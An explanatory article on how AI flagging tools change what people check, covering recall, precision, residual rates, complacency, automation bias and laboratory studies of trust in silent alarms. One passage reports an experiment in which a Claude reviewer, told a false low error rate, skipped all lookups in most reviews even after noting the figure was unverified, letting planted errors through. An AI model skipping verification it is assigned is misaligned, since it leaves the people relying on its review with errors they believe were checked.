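# Trusting an AI's silence: how flagging tools change what people check, and how to measure it

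## What flags do, and what users do with the rest

A flagging tool is software that examines a large body of material and marks the parts that may need a person's attention. Radiologists use such tools on X-rays, programmers on code, lawyers on document collections and security officers on luggage. Suppose an AI system highlights twelve passages in a 300-page contract file, and a reviewer reads those twelve, corrects three and signs off the whole file. This saves her a day's work and does no harm if the tool caught every problem. But if it missed a bad clause, she has approved that clause without anyone reading it.

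Each highlight is a flag, a mark that shows the user that an item or place may need attention. A page that the tool examined but didn't mark is an unflagged item. It is easy to describe what the reviewer did with the flags, but judging what she did with the rest of the file requires more terms.

### Four outcomes and four rates

An item either contains a real problem or does not, and the tool either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

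| | Tool flags the item | Tool leaves the item unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains a real problem | Correct flag | Miss |
| Item contains no problem | False alarm | Correct silence |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of all real problems that the tool flags. It is calculated from the top row of the table. Precision is the share of the tool's flags that mark real problems, calculated from the left column. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a real problem. It is a property of the material, so changing the tool doesn't change it. The residual rate is the share of unflagged items that contain a real problem, calculated from the right column. Statisticians call it the false omission rate, and lawyers call it elusion.

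Recall and the residual rate both depend on how many problems the tool misses, and they are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of all problems that the tool flags, while the residual rate is the share of unflagged items that have problems. When problems are rare, the residual rate is low even for a poor tool, because there were few problems to miss. So a reviewer who opens fifty unflagged pages and finds nothing wrong learns little about recall. Rarity also lowers precision, because even a careful tool will flag some items among thousands of harmless ones, and these false alarms can easily outnumber the real problems.

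"All real problems" includes problems the tool cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates flags for officials who review cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The simulated system looks for discrepancies in what applicants have reported, such as data-entry errors. If an applicant never disclosed income from a job, the documents contain no sign of it, so the system cannot flag it and the error stands. This is still a miss, but a recall figure that counts only errors visible in the file leaves it out. Unlike the clause on page 211, this error could not have been found by reading the unflagged pages.

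### Why catching more usually means more false alarms

Many flagging tools score each item by how likely it is to be a problem and flag every item whose score passes a threshold. The scores of real problems and harmless items overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

When the designer lowers the threshold, every flagged item stays flagged and some others gain a flag, so recall can rise but cannot fall. The newly flagged items show weaker signs of a problem, so precision usually drops because a smaller share of them are real problems. Raising the threshold makes flags fewer and more dependable, but more problems go unflagged. This pattern can fail in a particular batch, and it holds only for a tool of fixed ability. A tool that better separates problems from harmless items can improve both precision and recall.

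A tool built on a language model does not need a numerical threshold. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that developers can steer with written instructions. They can ask for only the most serious and certain defects, for as many findings as possible, or for something in between. These instructions move the tool along the same trade-off as a threshold would.

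The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for precision, reasoning that programmers bypass a noisy tool. Their rule takes the damage a correct finding prevents, then subtracts the time a person needs to verify the finding and the harm a false alarm does. For the automated checks they use while training models to write code, they favor recall over precision and accept oversensitive checks, because no programmer has to read the false alarms.

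Lawyers who search a company's records for evidence also put recall first. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a study of how people design AI for legal work, traces this preference to the Legal Track, a research programme that evaluated search methods for such cases. It reports that the programme's coordinators contrasted legal search with web search, where a few relevant results often satisfy the user and precision matters more. They also adopted an F measure, a single number that combines precision and recall. This number is useful for ranking tools, but it hides a difference that matters to users, because a tool with many false alarms and few misses can get the same score as one with few false alarms and many misses. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2023), a study of video anonymization, calls a high-recall AI "zealous" and a high-precision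 AI "restrained".

### Acting on flags and trusting their absence

Compliance is acting on a tool's flag, and reliance is treating the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. A pilot complies with a carburettor ice warning light by responding when it comes on, and relies on it by skipping the check for ice because the light is off. The contract reviewer both complied and relied within the same file.

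The distinction comes from research on alarms. It emerged from an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. The engineer Joachim Meyer later set it out in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* as a general account of how people respond to warning systems. Later laboratory work has tested how independently the two responses vary.

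How readily a user should comply with flags depends on precision, since acting on them is worthwhile when most are real. How far she should rely on the tool when it flags nothing depends on the residual rate. The stakes matter in both cases. Her daily work gives her good information about precision but almost none about the residual rate. She discovers a false alarm when she follows a flag and finds nothing wrong, but she discovers a miss only if she, or somebody after her, examines an item the tool passed over. If she checks fewer of those items, she finds fewer misses, so the tool seems better to her.

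Researchers who evaluate flagging tools also find it harder to check what a tool missed than what it flagged. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that searches published AI papers for mistakes. To estimate its precision, human researchers judged all 316 flags it raised in a sample of 60 papers. They had no similar list of the mistakes it missed, so to estimate recall they had to inject 90 mistakes of their own and count how many the checker flagged.

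It is even harder to observe whether a person skipped something. A reviewer who complies with a flag leaves a record, such as a correction, a comment or an order for a further test. Skipping an unflagged page leaves no record, but neither does reading it and finding nothing wrong. Compliance is therefore easier to count. Trębacz and colleagues, for instance, track how often programmers change their code after a comment from the tool. They also track approved changes that later need repair, which picks up problems that got through but does not show whether anybody had read the code.

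Asking users how much they trust a tool does not reliably show how much they depend on it. A slide presentation from the National Academies distinguishes trust, a subjective attitude, from dependence, an objective behaviour, and advises against using trust as a proxy for dependence because the correlation between them is often low. Measuring dependence instead requires recording where people look, timing how long they spend on each item, secretly placing known problems in their normal workload (seeded items), or re-examining a sample of the unflagged items.

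### Complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Reliance is a neutral term that covers both sensible and reckless skipping, while complacency is a criticism that means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Establishing complacency requires showing that a user skipped something and estimating how much checking the situation called for, which involves calculating the harm from skipping.

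Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. The vigilance decrement means that people become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, and it occurs even without a tool.

The contract reviewer could show any of these. Suppose her tool is known to overlook a bad clause in every second or third file, and one bad clause can cost the client a fortune. If she skips the unflagged pages anyway, she is complacent. Suppose instead that the tool flags a clause as a breach of company policy, but the policy is open on her desk and plainly permits the clause. If she strikes it out, she shows automation bias, because she had the evidence and discounted it. Finally, suppose the tool is out of service and she reads all 300 pages herself, looking for one rare defect. If she keeps looking throughout but is more likely to overlook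 it in the last hour than in the first, that is the vigilance decrement.

Real cases are harder to classify. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, classify cases by the tool's error: incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. Other researchers also count some failures to notice an unflagged problem as automation bias, so the same skipped page can be called either. A reviewer might also read an unflagged clause, doubt it, and let it pass because the tool had not marked it. The tool's error was a miss, but "complacency" describes her poorly because she did read the clause.

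*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, aims to explain both phenomena with one model based on attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Watching a dependable system for rare failures is also long, dull work, and people get worse at detection during such work, an effect called the vigilance decrement. If a user overlooks one of the tool's misses after two hours, the cause could be trust in the tool or the time spent searching. Separating the two requires a comparison with people who do the same search without the tool.

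### What the user is supposed to check

Whether the contract reviewer did anything wrong depends on what her employer had asked her to do. In many workplaces, the tool adds flags but the user must still check everything. For example, a US regulation on medical image software, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers programs that mark or highlight parts of an image to direct a clinician's attention. It states that such a program is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist".

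Radiologists can see the flags at different points in their review. In concurrent reading, they see them from the start. An order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020) includes a commenter's example of software that shows its marks during the clinician's standard review. In second reading, radiologists see the flags only after their own unaided search. An Innolitics listing of an FDA clearance describes software for Samsung X-ray systems that marks suspected lung nodules and aids the physician "as a second reader". Second reading keeps the marks from steering the physician's own search, although a physician who knows that marks will follow may still search less hard.

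Elsewhere, users have official permission to skip whatever the tool doesn't select. A well-documented example from cervical screening is the ThinPrep Integrated Imager, a computerised microscope for Pap test slides. According to Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the device images the whole area of cells in about 90 seconds and stores the positions of 22 fields of view. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist who examines cells, then looks at those fields. If she finds nothing abnormal in them, she completes the diagnosis without viewing the rest of the slide. If she marks even one field as abnormal, the microscope guides her through the entire area of cells. The device selects 22 fields on healthy slides too, so its selections show where to look first and don't indicate that anything is wrong there.

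*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes a narrower procedure than Pap screening, where one abnormal field prompts a review of the rest of the slide. In its simulation, a successful review corrects the specific error that the system flagged and leaves any other error in the same category of the case uncorrected.

When an institution lets users skip what a tool hasn't flagged, misses are a known consequence of its procedure. A cytotechnologist who follows the procedure and misses an abnormal cell outside the 22 fields has done her job correctly. The institution can test the procedure as a whole. Hologic reports such a trial for the imager's predecessor, in which four US laboratories screened slides by hand and then screened them again with the machine 48 days later.

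Over-reliance in the strict sense occurs when the employer or the law requires the user to check everything, but the user checks only the flagged items. On paper, this workplace looks the same as one where people follow the rule, so the institution believes that both a machine and a person have examined every item, when only the machine has examined the unflagged ones. Trębacz and colleagues describe this risk in software development, where teams could start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety rather than one layer of defence among several.

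Users may not be solely to blame when they skip pages. Someone told to read 300 pages, with an hour to spare and four other files waiting, has in effect been given permission to skip. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency occurs under these same conditions.

### Does high recall cause the skipping?

A tool tuned for high recall leaves few problems unflagged. Users who notice this may conclude, with some reason, that unflagged material is safe, and stop reading it. If over-reliance develops this way, high recall causes it, and people are least likely to catch the problems that the best tools miss.

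The list itself could also cause users to neglect the unflagged pages. Any set of flags splits the material into a part to examine and a part to leave, uses up the time available, and gives the user a natural place to stop. A mediocre tool would then draw people away from the unflagged pages as much as an excellent one. People fear that high recall makes users check less, but it might even make them check more. The false alarms that usually come with it could teach users to distrust the tool and search for themselves, and a longer list takes them through more of the material.

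These explanations make different predictions about one tool at two settings. If users examine less of the unflagged material at the high-recall setting than at the high-precision setting, recall is at least part of the reason they check less. If they examine equally little at both, and less than people who have no tool, the presence of a list is enough to explain the reduction. An experiment that compares a single setting with no tool can show that flags changed what people check, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

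## When skipping unflagged items is reasonable

Skipping the items a tool leaves unflagged may be a sensible use of a reader's time, depending on how many problems remain in those items, how likely she is to spot one, and how much harm a missed problem does.

### Two tools and the same 10,000 items

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items contain a problem. Tool A raises 1,000 flags and catches 95 of the problems, while Tool B raises 100 flags and catches 70. Suppose also that people find 80% of the problems in the items they examine.

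| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Flags | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 9.5% | 70% |
| Unflagged items | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Problems among the unflagged items | 5 | 30 |
| Residual rate | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 330 |
| Finds lost by skipping them | 4 | 24 |

A user of tool A who skips every unflagged item avoids 9,000 checks but misses four problems she would have found by checking, 80% of the five that remain. With tool B, she avoids 9,900 checks but misses 24 problems she would have found, six times as many. She would have trouble noticing the difference from experience because most batches of 100 unflagged items contain no problems with either tool. The chance that a random batch contains a problem is about 5% with tool A and about 26% with tool B.

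### The break-even rule

Examining one more unflagged item is worthwhile when

residual rate × chance of finding the problem × loss avoided > cost of looking.

The product of the first two terms is the chance that checking an item finds a problem. For tool A this is 1/1,800 × 0.8, or 1 in 2,250, so checking is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed problem exceeds 2,250 times the value of the time spent checking. For tool B the chance is about 1 in 412, so the break-even loss is about 412 times that value. If checking an item takes one minute, tool A's user should keep reading only if a missed problem would do more harm than losing 37.5 hours of her time. The threshold is just under seven hours for tool B's user and 125 minutes for someone with no tool. OpenAI's automated code reviewer uses a similar comparison of benefits and drawbacks to determine whether to raise a flag.

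Now suppose missing a problem is 1,000 times as bad as having to check an item. Skipping the unflagged items is then a mistake with tool B but not with tool A. So if an experimenter finds that people read less of the unflagged material when recall is higher, that alone doesn't show complacency, because people following the rule would do the same.

The rule averages over all unflagged items, which may hide large differences between them. Suppose three of tool A's five misses are among the 300 items that scored just below its threshold. The break-even loss is then 125 times the cost of looking for those 300 items, and more than 5,400 times for the other 8,700. A user who can see the scores might reasonably read the 300 and skip the rest.

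### When people miss what the tool misses

The 80% figure is people's detection rate for all problems, but the rule requires their rate for the problems the tool missed, which may be harder to detect. If people working alone find 80 of the 100 problems, all 80 could be among the 95 that tool A flags. They would then find no problems by reading its 9,000 unflagged items, however high the stakes.

Tool B catches 70 problems, so people who find 80 must find at least ten of the 30 it misses. Their detection rate on its misses is therefore at least one third, and the break-even loss is at most 990 times the cost of looking. If people find everything the tool misses, the break-even loss falls to 1,800 times that cost with tool A and 330 times with tool B. People's general skill is a weaker guide to the value of a second look when a tool's recall is higher.

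### Team recall

Team recall is the share of all problems that the person and the tool catch together:

team recall = R·a + (1 − R)·v·h

Here R is the tool's recall, a is the share of its correct flags that the user accepts, v is the share of unflagged items that she examines, and h is the share of problems in those examined items that she detects. The formula assumes that she picks the unflagged items at random. If she has a good sense of where to look, she will find more.

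Suppose she accepts every correct flag and finds 80% of the problems in what she reads, so a = 1 and h = 0.8. If her tool has 70% recall and she reads every unflagged item, team recall is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.94. Her employer then buys a tool with 80% recall, and she stops reading the unflagged items. Team recall falls by 14 points to 0.80, even though the tool's recall rose by 10 points. To prevent any loss, she would have had to keep reading at least 87.5% of the unflagged items.

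The harm occurs only if she was reading unflagged items before. If she had never looked at them, the new tool would have raised team recall from 0.70 to 0.80. A large enough improvement in the tool also makes up for the lost reading. With tool A's 95% recall, she could skip every unflagged item and team recall would still be slightly above 0.94, provided she accepted every correct flag. But 905 of tool A's 1,000 flags are false alarms, and if they lead her to dismiss a tenth of the correct flags, team recall drops to 0.855.

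Checking only flagged items can be reasonable even if it lowers team recall. If the 80% tool also raises 100 flags, reviewers who check only those items find fourteen fewer problems but make 9,900 fewer checks. That is a bad trade only if finding one more problem is worth more than about 707 checks.

### Moray's objection to the word "complacent"

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first specifying the optimal rate of checking. An operator who checks at that rate will still miss some failures, so a miss doesn't show that she was careless. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety firm Aerossurance, quotes their warning that the label blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

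*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the argument to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a cost to how people divided their attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more "expensive" way, but they became more efficient over time. The paper considers this inconsistent with the earlier conclusion that complacency caused their poor monitoring. Its optimum stays the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the break-even rule, people should check less as misses become rarer. The same person could therefore count as complacent under one cost model but not the other.

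Moray's standard is hard to apply in practice because it requires the residual rate, which users rarely know and can misjudge after a few uneventful experiences. Aerossurance describes a British railway crew who walked back from a work site while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, and the second walk led to a near miss. The whole crew agreed that complacency had played a part.

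The residual rate also changes over time. Suppose the number of problems among the 10,000 items rises from 100 to 300 while tool A keeps its 95% recall and flags the same share of harmless items. It then misses fifteen problems, about 1 in 590 unflagged items, and the break-even loss falls from 2,250 to about 740 times the cost of looking. The user might notice that her list has grown from 1,000 flags to about 1,170. If a new kind of problem appears that the tool cannot detect, the list may not change. In either case, last year's rate of checking could now be too low.

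### How long to look, and what a wrong error rate does

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI-written draft that is wrong with probability q. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute helps less than the one before, so the checker should eventually stop. The best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†), where q† is the error rate below which checking is not worth the time. It equals κ divided by the extra time lost when an error escapes instead of being repaired. If κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, q† is about 0.85%.

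So as long as q is above q†, a checker who knows q will let errors through at the rate q†, however good the AI is. A draft error rate of 8.5% calls for about 11.5 minutes of checking and a rate of 1.7% for about 3.5 minutes, but 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error in both cases. A better AI saves time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished drafts, because the checker reasonably responds by checking less. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and the escape rate varies somewhat under other curves.

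The model also shows how much time a checker loses by misjudging an AI's error rate. Suppose the AI makes enough errors that she would do some checking whether she guessed the rate too low or too high. If she thinks it errs ten times less often than it does, she saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the errors she misses are counted. If she thinks it errs ten times more often than it does, she loses only 7 minutes. In this model, then, someone unsure of the error rate should lean towards checking.

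Measuring the error rate also takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that checking is not worthwhile takes about 3/q† audited drafts, all of them clean, or 352 in his example. The same method applies to sampling unflagged items. If missing a problem is as bad as spending 1,000 looks, skipping is reasonable at any residual rate below 1 in 800, and showing that the rate is that low takes about 2,400 items, all clean. Tool A, which has a residual rate of 1 in 1,800, would pass this test only about a quarter of the time, even though skipping its unflagged items would be reasonable.

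Lijo, an independent researcher who prepared the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, tested the model on AI reviewers, with no human participants. A Claude model reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which made a full check worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5%.

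When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked either nothing or everything in almost every review. At a 2% error rate, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it made all nine lookups in every review. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model acknowledged that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

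Skipping was the right choice based on the 3% figure, but it was costly at the true rate. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong number alone can produce behavior that looks like complacency. It doesn't show how people would behave, since few people are given a written price for every check and every error. It also covers only one reviewer model and a small number of planted errors.

A reviewer in Lijo's experiment also checked too much. The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, low enough to make review unnecessary at these prices. The reviewer, who had no information about the error rate, checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing.

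### Does human effort fall as AI quality rises?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied people's effort with a model and an experiment on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's signal and decides whether a candidate is good. She can follow the signal, or investigate at a cost C and get the answer right for certain. She investigates only when the signal leaves her unsure, with the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine leaves her unsure less often, so she investigates fewer candidates.

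Accuracy can fall as a result. Suppose half the candidates are good and an investigation costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. With a machine that is right 75% of the time on its own, the recruiter investigates 80% of candidates and decides correctly in 99% of cases. With a machine that is right 87.5% of the time, she investigates about 41% and decides correctly in 98.4%. Her accuracy is lowest when the machine is moderately accurate, since she investigates everyone if it is useless and doesn't need to investigate anyone if it is perfect.

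Yet she is better off with the better machine, because it halves her effort and lowers her accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Given how she weighs effort against accuracy, she isn't complacent. Her employer may disagree, since it bears the consequences of a bad hire but doesn't do the investigating. The model also exaggerates what effort can achieve by assuming that it always leads to the right decision. Dell'Acqua notes that with fallible recruiters accuracy could still dip, but a useless machine would no longer lead to perfect decisions.

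He hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's score. One group worked without AI. The other groups received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or nearly all of the time, and their instructions stated the accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice. The main analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

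Recruiters followed the 85% AI in about 74% of cases and the 75% AI in about 53%. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, around 20 seconds, while those with the 75% AI spent roughly 10 seconds more. All the groups opened about the same number of sections in each application, so the extra seconds may have gone into thinking about the information rather than looking for more.

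The accuracy results are weaker. Recruiters made the right interview decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, about 74.4% with the 85% AI and about 75.4% with the 75% AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the 75% AI led to better decisions is based on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference on that score is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

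Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead from the same numbers that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better to follow it every time, because their accuracy was more than ten points below the AI's own. He also points out that the instructions said one tool had performed "very well" and the other "well", in addition to giving different percentages, so it is unclear which difference people responded to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time.

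The experiment shows that people can work harder when they have a weaker tool, but it didn't test what they do with unflagged material, because the AI gave a recommendation on every candidate. The tools also differed in overall accuracy rather than in the balance between recall and precision.

### Deciding in advance who searches the rest

An employer can set a policy for unflagged items instead of leaving the choice to each user. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares such policies in a simulation, with no human reviewers and no working AI tool. The simulation takes errors that auditors recorded in real cases, flags a random 80% of those an AI could in principle detect, and adds enough false alarms to make one flag in five wrong. From October 2027, US states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, and 27 jurisdictions start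 at or above that threshold.

If reviewers check only the flags, 19 of the 27 get below 6%. If they ignore the flags and search the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest, 25 do. If they check all the flags first and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk, 26 do. Searching by risk alone takes a median of about seven times as long as this combined policy, partly because the simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and searching one category of a case takes ten.

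In Massachusetts, reviewers who check only flagged cases run out of them before the state gets below the 6% threshold, so they also need to search unflagged cases. In California, checking the flagged cases is enough. In Delaware, Mississippi, Nevada, Alabama and Arizona, checking only flagged cases can cost less than doing both, so it is reasonable to skip the rest. The value of finding another error drops abruptly once a state is below the threshold, because the correction that gets it there saves it a large penalty and further corrections don't reduce the penalty.

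Under the combined policy, nobody searches the rest of a case that has a flag, which is part of the reason the District of Columbia narrowly misses the threshold. Having reviewers also search the unflagged categories of flagged cases brings all 27 jurisdictions below 6% but usually costs more. Because flagged cases are not searched further, the combined policy is weakened more when reviewers fail to correct flagged errors than when the AI fails to flag them. If reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%, the policy succeeds in 24 jurisdictions. If the AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, it succeeds in 25, because many of the missed errors are in cases that reviewers search later.

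The estimated value of that later search depends on how well people find errors that the AI cannot. In the simulation, an ordinary search has a 50% chance of correcting every error in a category, including income that the applicant never reported. A reviewer with ten minutes and the same documents might be no better than the AI at noticing such income. Searching the unflagged cases would then recover less than it does in the simulation.

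## Laboratory tests of trust in a silent alarm

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, these men were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

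### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface at one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes sessions of one hour, two hours, and two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

After the first half hour, volunteers missed more skips. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10%, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The half-hour break restored performance fully. In another version, volunteers got a telephone call after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and they improved sharply. But Mackworth's warning to be on high alert because an aircraft was entering a danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research,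 counts the call as an interruption. Interruptions and feedback on performance reduced the decline, while urging people to be attentive did not.

Researchers still disagree about what declines when a volunteer reports fewer skips. The volunteer may have become worse at telling a skip from a normal step, or more reluctant to report one when unsure. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became less able to see the difference. Jerison and Pickett pointed out that people might stop attending to the display. An experimenter who records only people's answers can't easily distinguish this from the other two causes.

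### Constant and varying reliability

Mackworth's volunteers had no tool to trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people on a flight simulation in which a computer did part of the watching (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail for a group of 24 adults.

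Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one meter shifted from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

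For one group, the computer's reliability was constant, with either 14 or nine of the 16 faults detected in every ten-minute block. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The report describes no false alarms, so reliability here means recall. The researchers told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

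In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In each of the 11 blocks that followed, the group with varying reliability did better. It soon caught more than 80% of the computer's misses, while the group with constant reliability caught about a third. The two groups reacted equally fast and had done equally well when they monitored the meters by hand. The researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still didn't catch up.

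The person and computer together caught slightly more faults when the computer's reliability varied, because the person caught more of the faults it missed. When its reliability was constantly high, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block and the person caught about a third of the other two, for a total of about 14.7. When its reliability varied, the computer caught an average of 11.5 and the person caught 80% of the remaining 4.5, for a total of 15.1.

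Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. To their surprise, it made no significant difference whether the constant computer caught 14 faults or nine. This counts against the idea that high recall makes people stop looking, but the experiment had only 24 people spread over four versions of the automation and could easily have missed a real effect.

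The instructions to concentrate on the other two tasks may also explain some of the neglect. Moray's objection to the word "complacent" applies here too, because the experiment set no optimal rate of checking. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught the computer's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. The imperfect monitor therefore led people to neglect the meters only when they also had other tasks to do.

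### Separating false alarms from misses

Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, so people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance, so people check for themselves while the tool is silent. If the two responses are independent, each kind of error affects only one of them, even when a tool makes both. This would also be the sensible way to respond, since how far people should trust a tool's silence depends on its residual rate.

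Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students in four groups. The students steered a drifting ball with a joystick and watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value was outside a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Trials lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had answered correctly.

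One group had no aid and another had a perfect one, a synthetic voice that spoke when the gauge went out of range. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. Students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. After 20 practice trials, they did 80 more.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 8 |
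| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| Recall | 100% | 20% |
| Precision | 56% | 100% |
| Residual rate | 0% | 44% |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Steering error before any failure or alarm | 243 | 182 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alarms about as fast as students with the perfect aid, who took 0.41 seconds. They also checked the gauge when the aid was silent, and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

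False alarms slowed students down by about a second, which suggests that they read the gauge before answering. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid eventually agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, but they still accepted 35% of its false ones.

The researchers measured reliance by how well students steered in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who trusted the aid's silence could watch only the ball during that time. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent. They seem to have been checking the gauge, although their aid never missed a failure and the checking gained them nothing. They were also worse than students with no aid at telling a failure from a normal reading, and took 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for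 students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable and more annoying than misses, so people may come to see the aid as generally error-prone without asking which errors it makes. They also suggest that the frequent alarms themselves may have been disruptive, in which case some of the poor steering came from distraction rather than from checking the gauge.

Other experiments partly agree. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to support a strong claim. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler used a visual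 search task and found that false alarms affected reliance but misses didn't affect compliance. The psychologist Stephen Rice found smaller effects of false alarms on reliance and of misses on compliance. The evidence that false alarms weaken trust in silence is therefore more consistent than the evidence that misses weaken trust in alarms.

### What this implies for a high-recall tool

The two faulty aids behave much like one detector at two extreme thresholds, one set to catch everything and the other to raise no false alarms. If high recall in itself made people stop checking, students with the first aid should have looked at the gauge less and had more attention for steering. But they steered no better than students with the miss-prone aid and, if anything, worse, though the difference could be chance. At this extreme setting, the false alarms that came with high recall seem to have kept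 people checking.

This protection may not carry over to other work. The students could check the gauge by glancing down the screen. A contract reviewer who distrusts her tool because of its false alarms may want to read the unflagged pages too, but she has already spent the time she needs for that on the false alarms. A better tool, with high recall and few false alarms, would lose whatever protection the false alarms gave. Students with the perfect aid steered well while it was silent, as they should have, but a tool that misses one problem in a hundred would give its users almost the same experience.

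### Omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but sometimes failed to announce an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97% of them. The paper calls it an error of omission when a user does nothing because the aid gave no alert.

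Both groups watched the same instruments, so tiredness or difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. But the experiment tested the aid at only one level of reliability, so it doesn't show whether high recall caused the gap.

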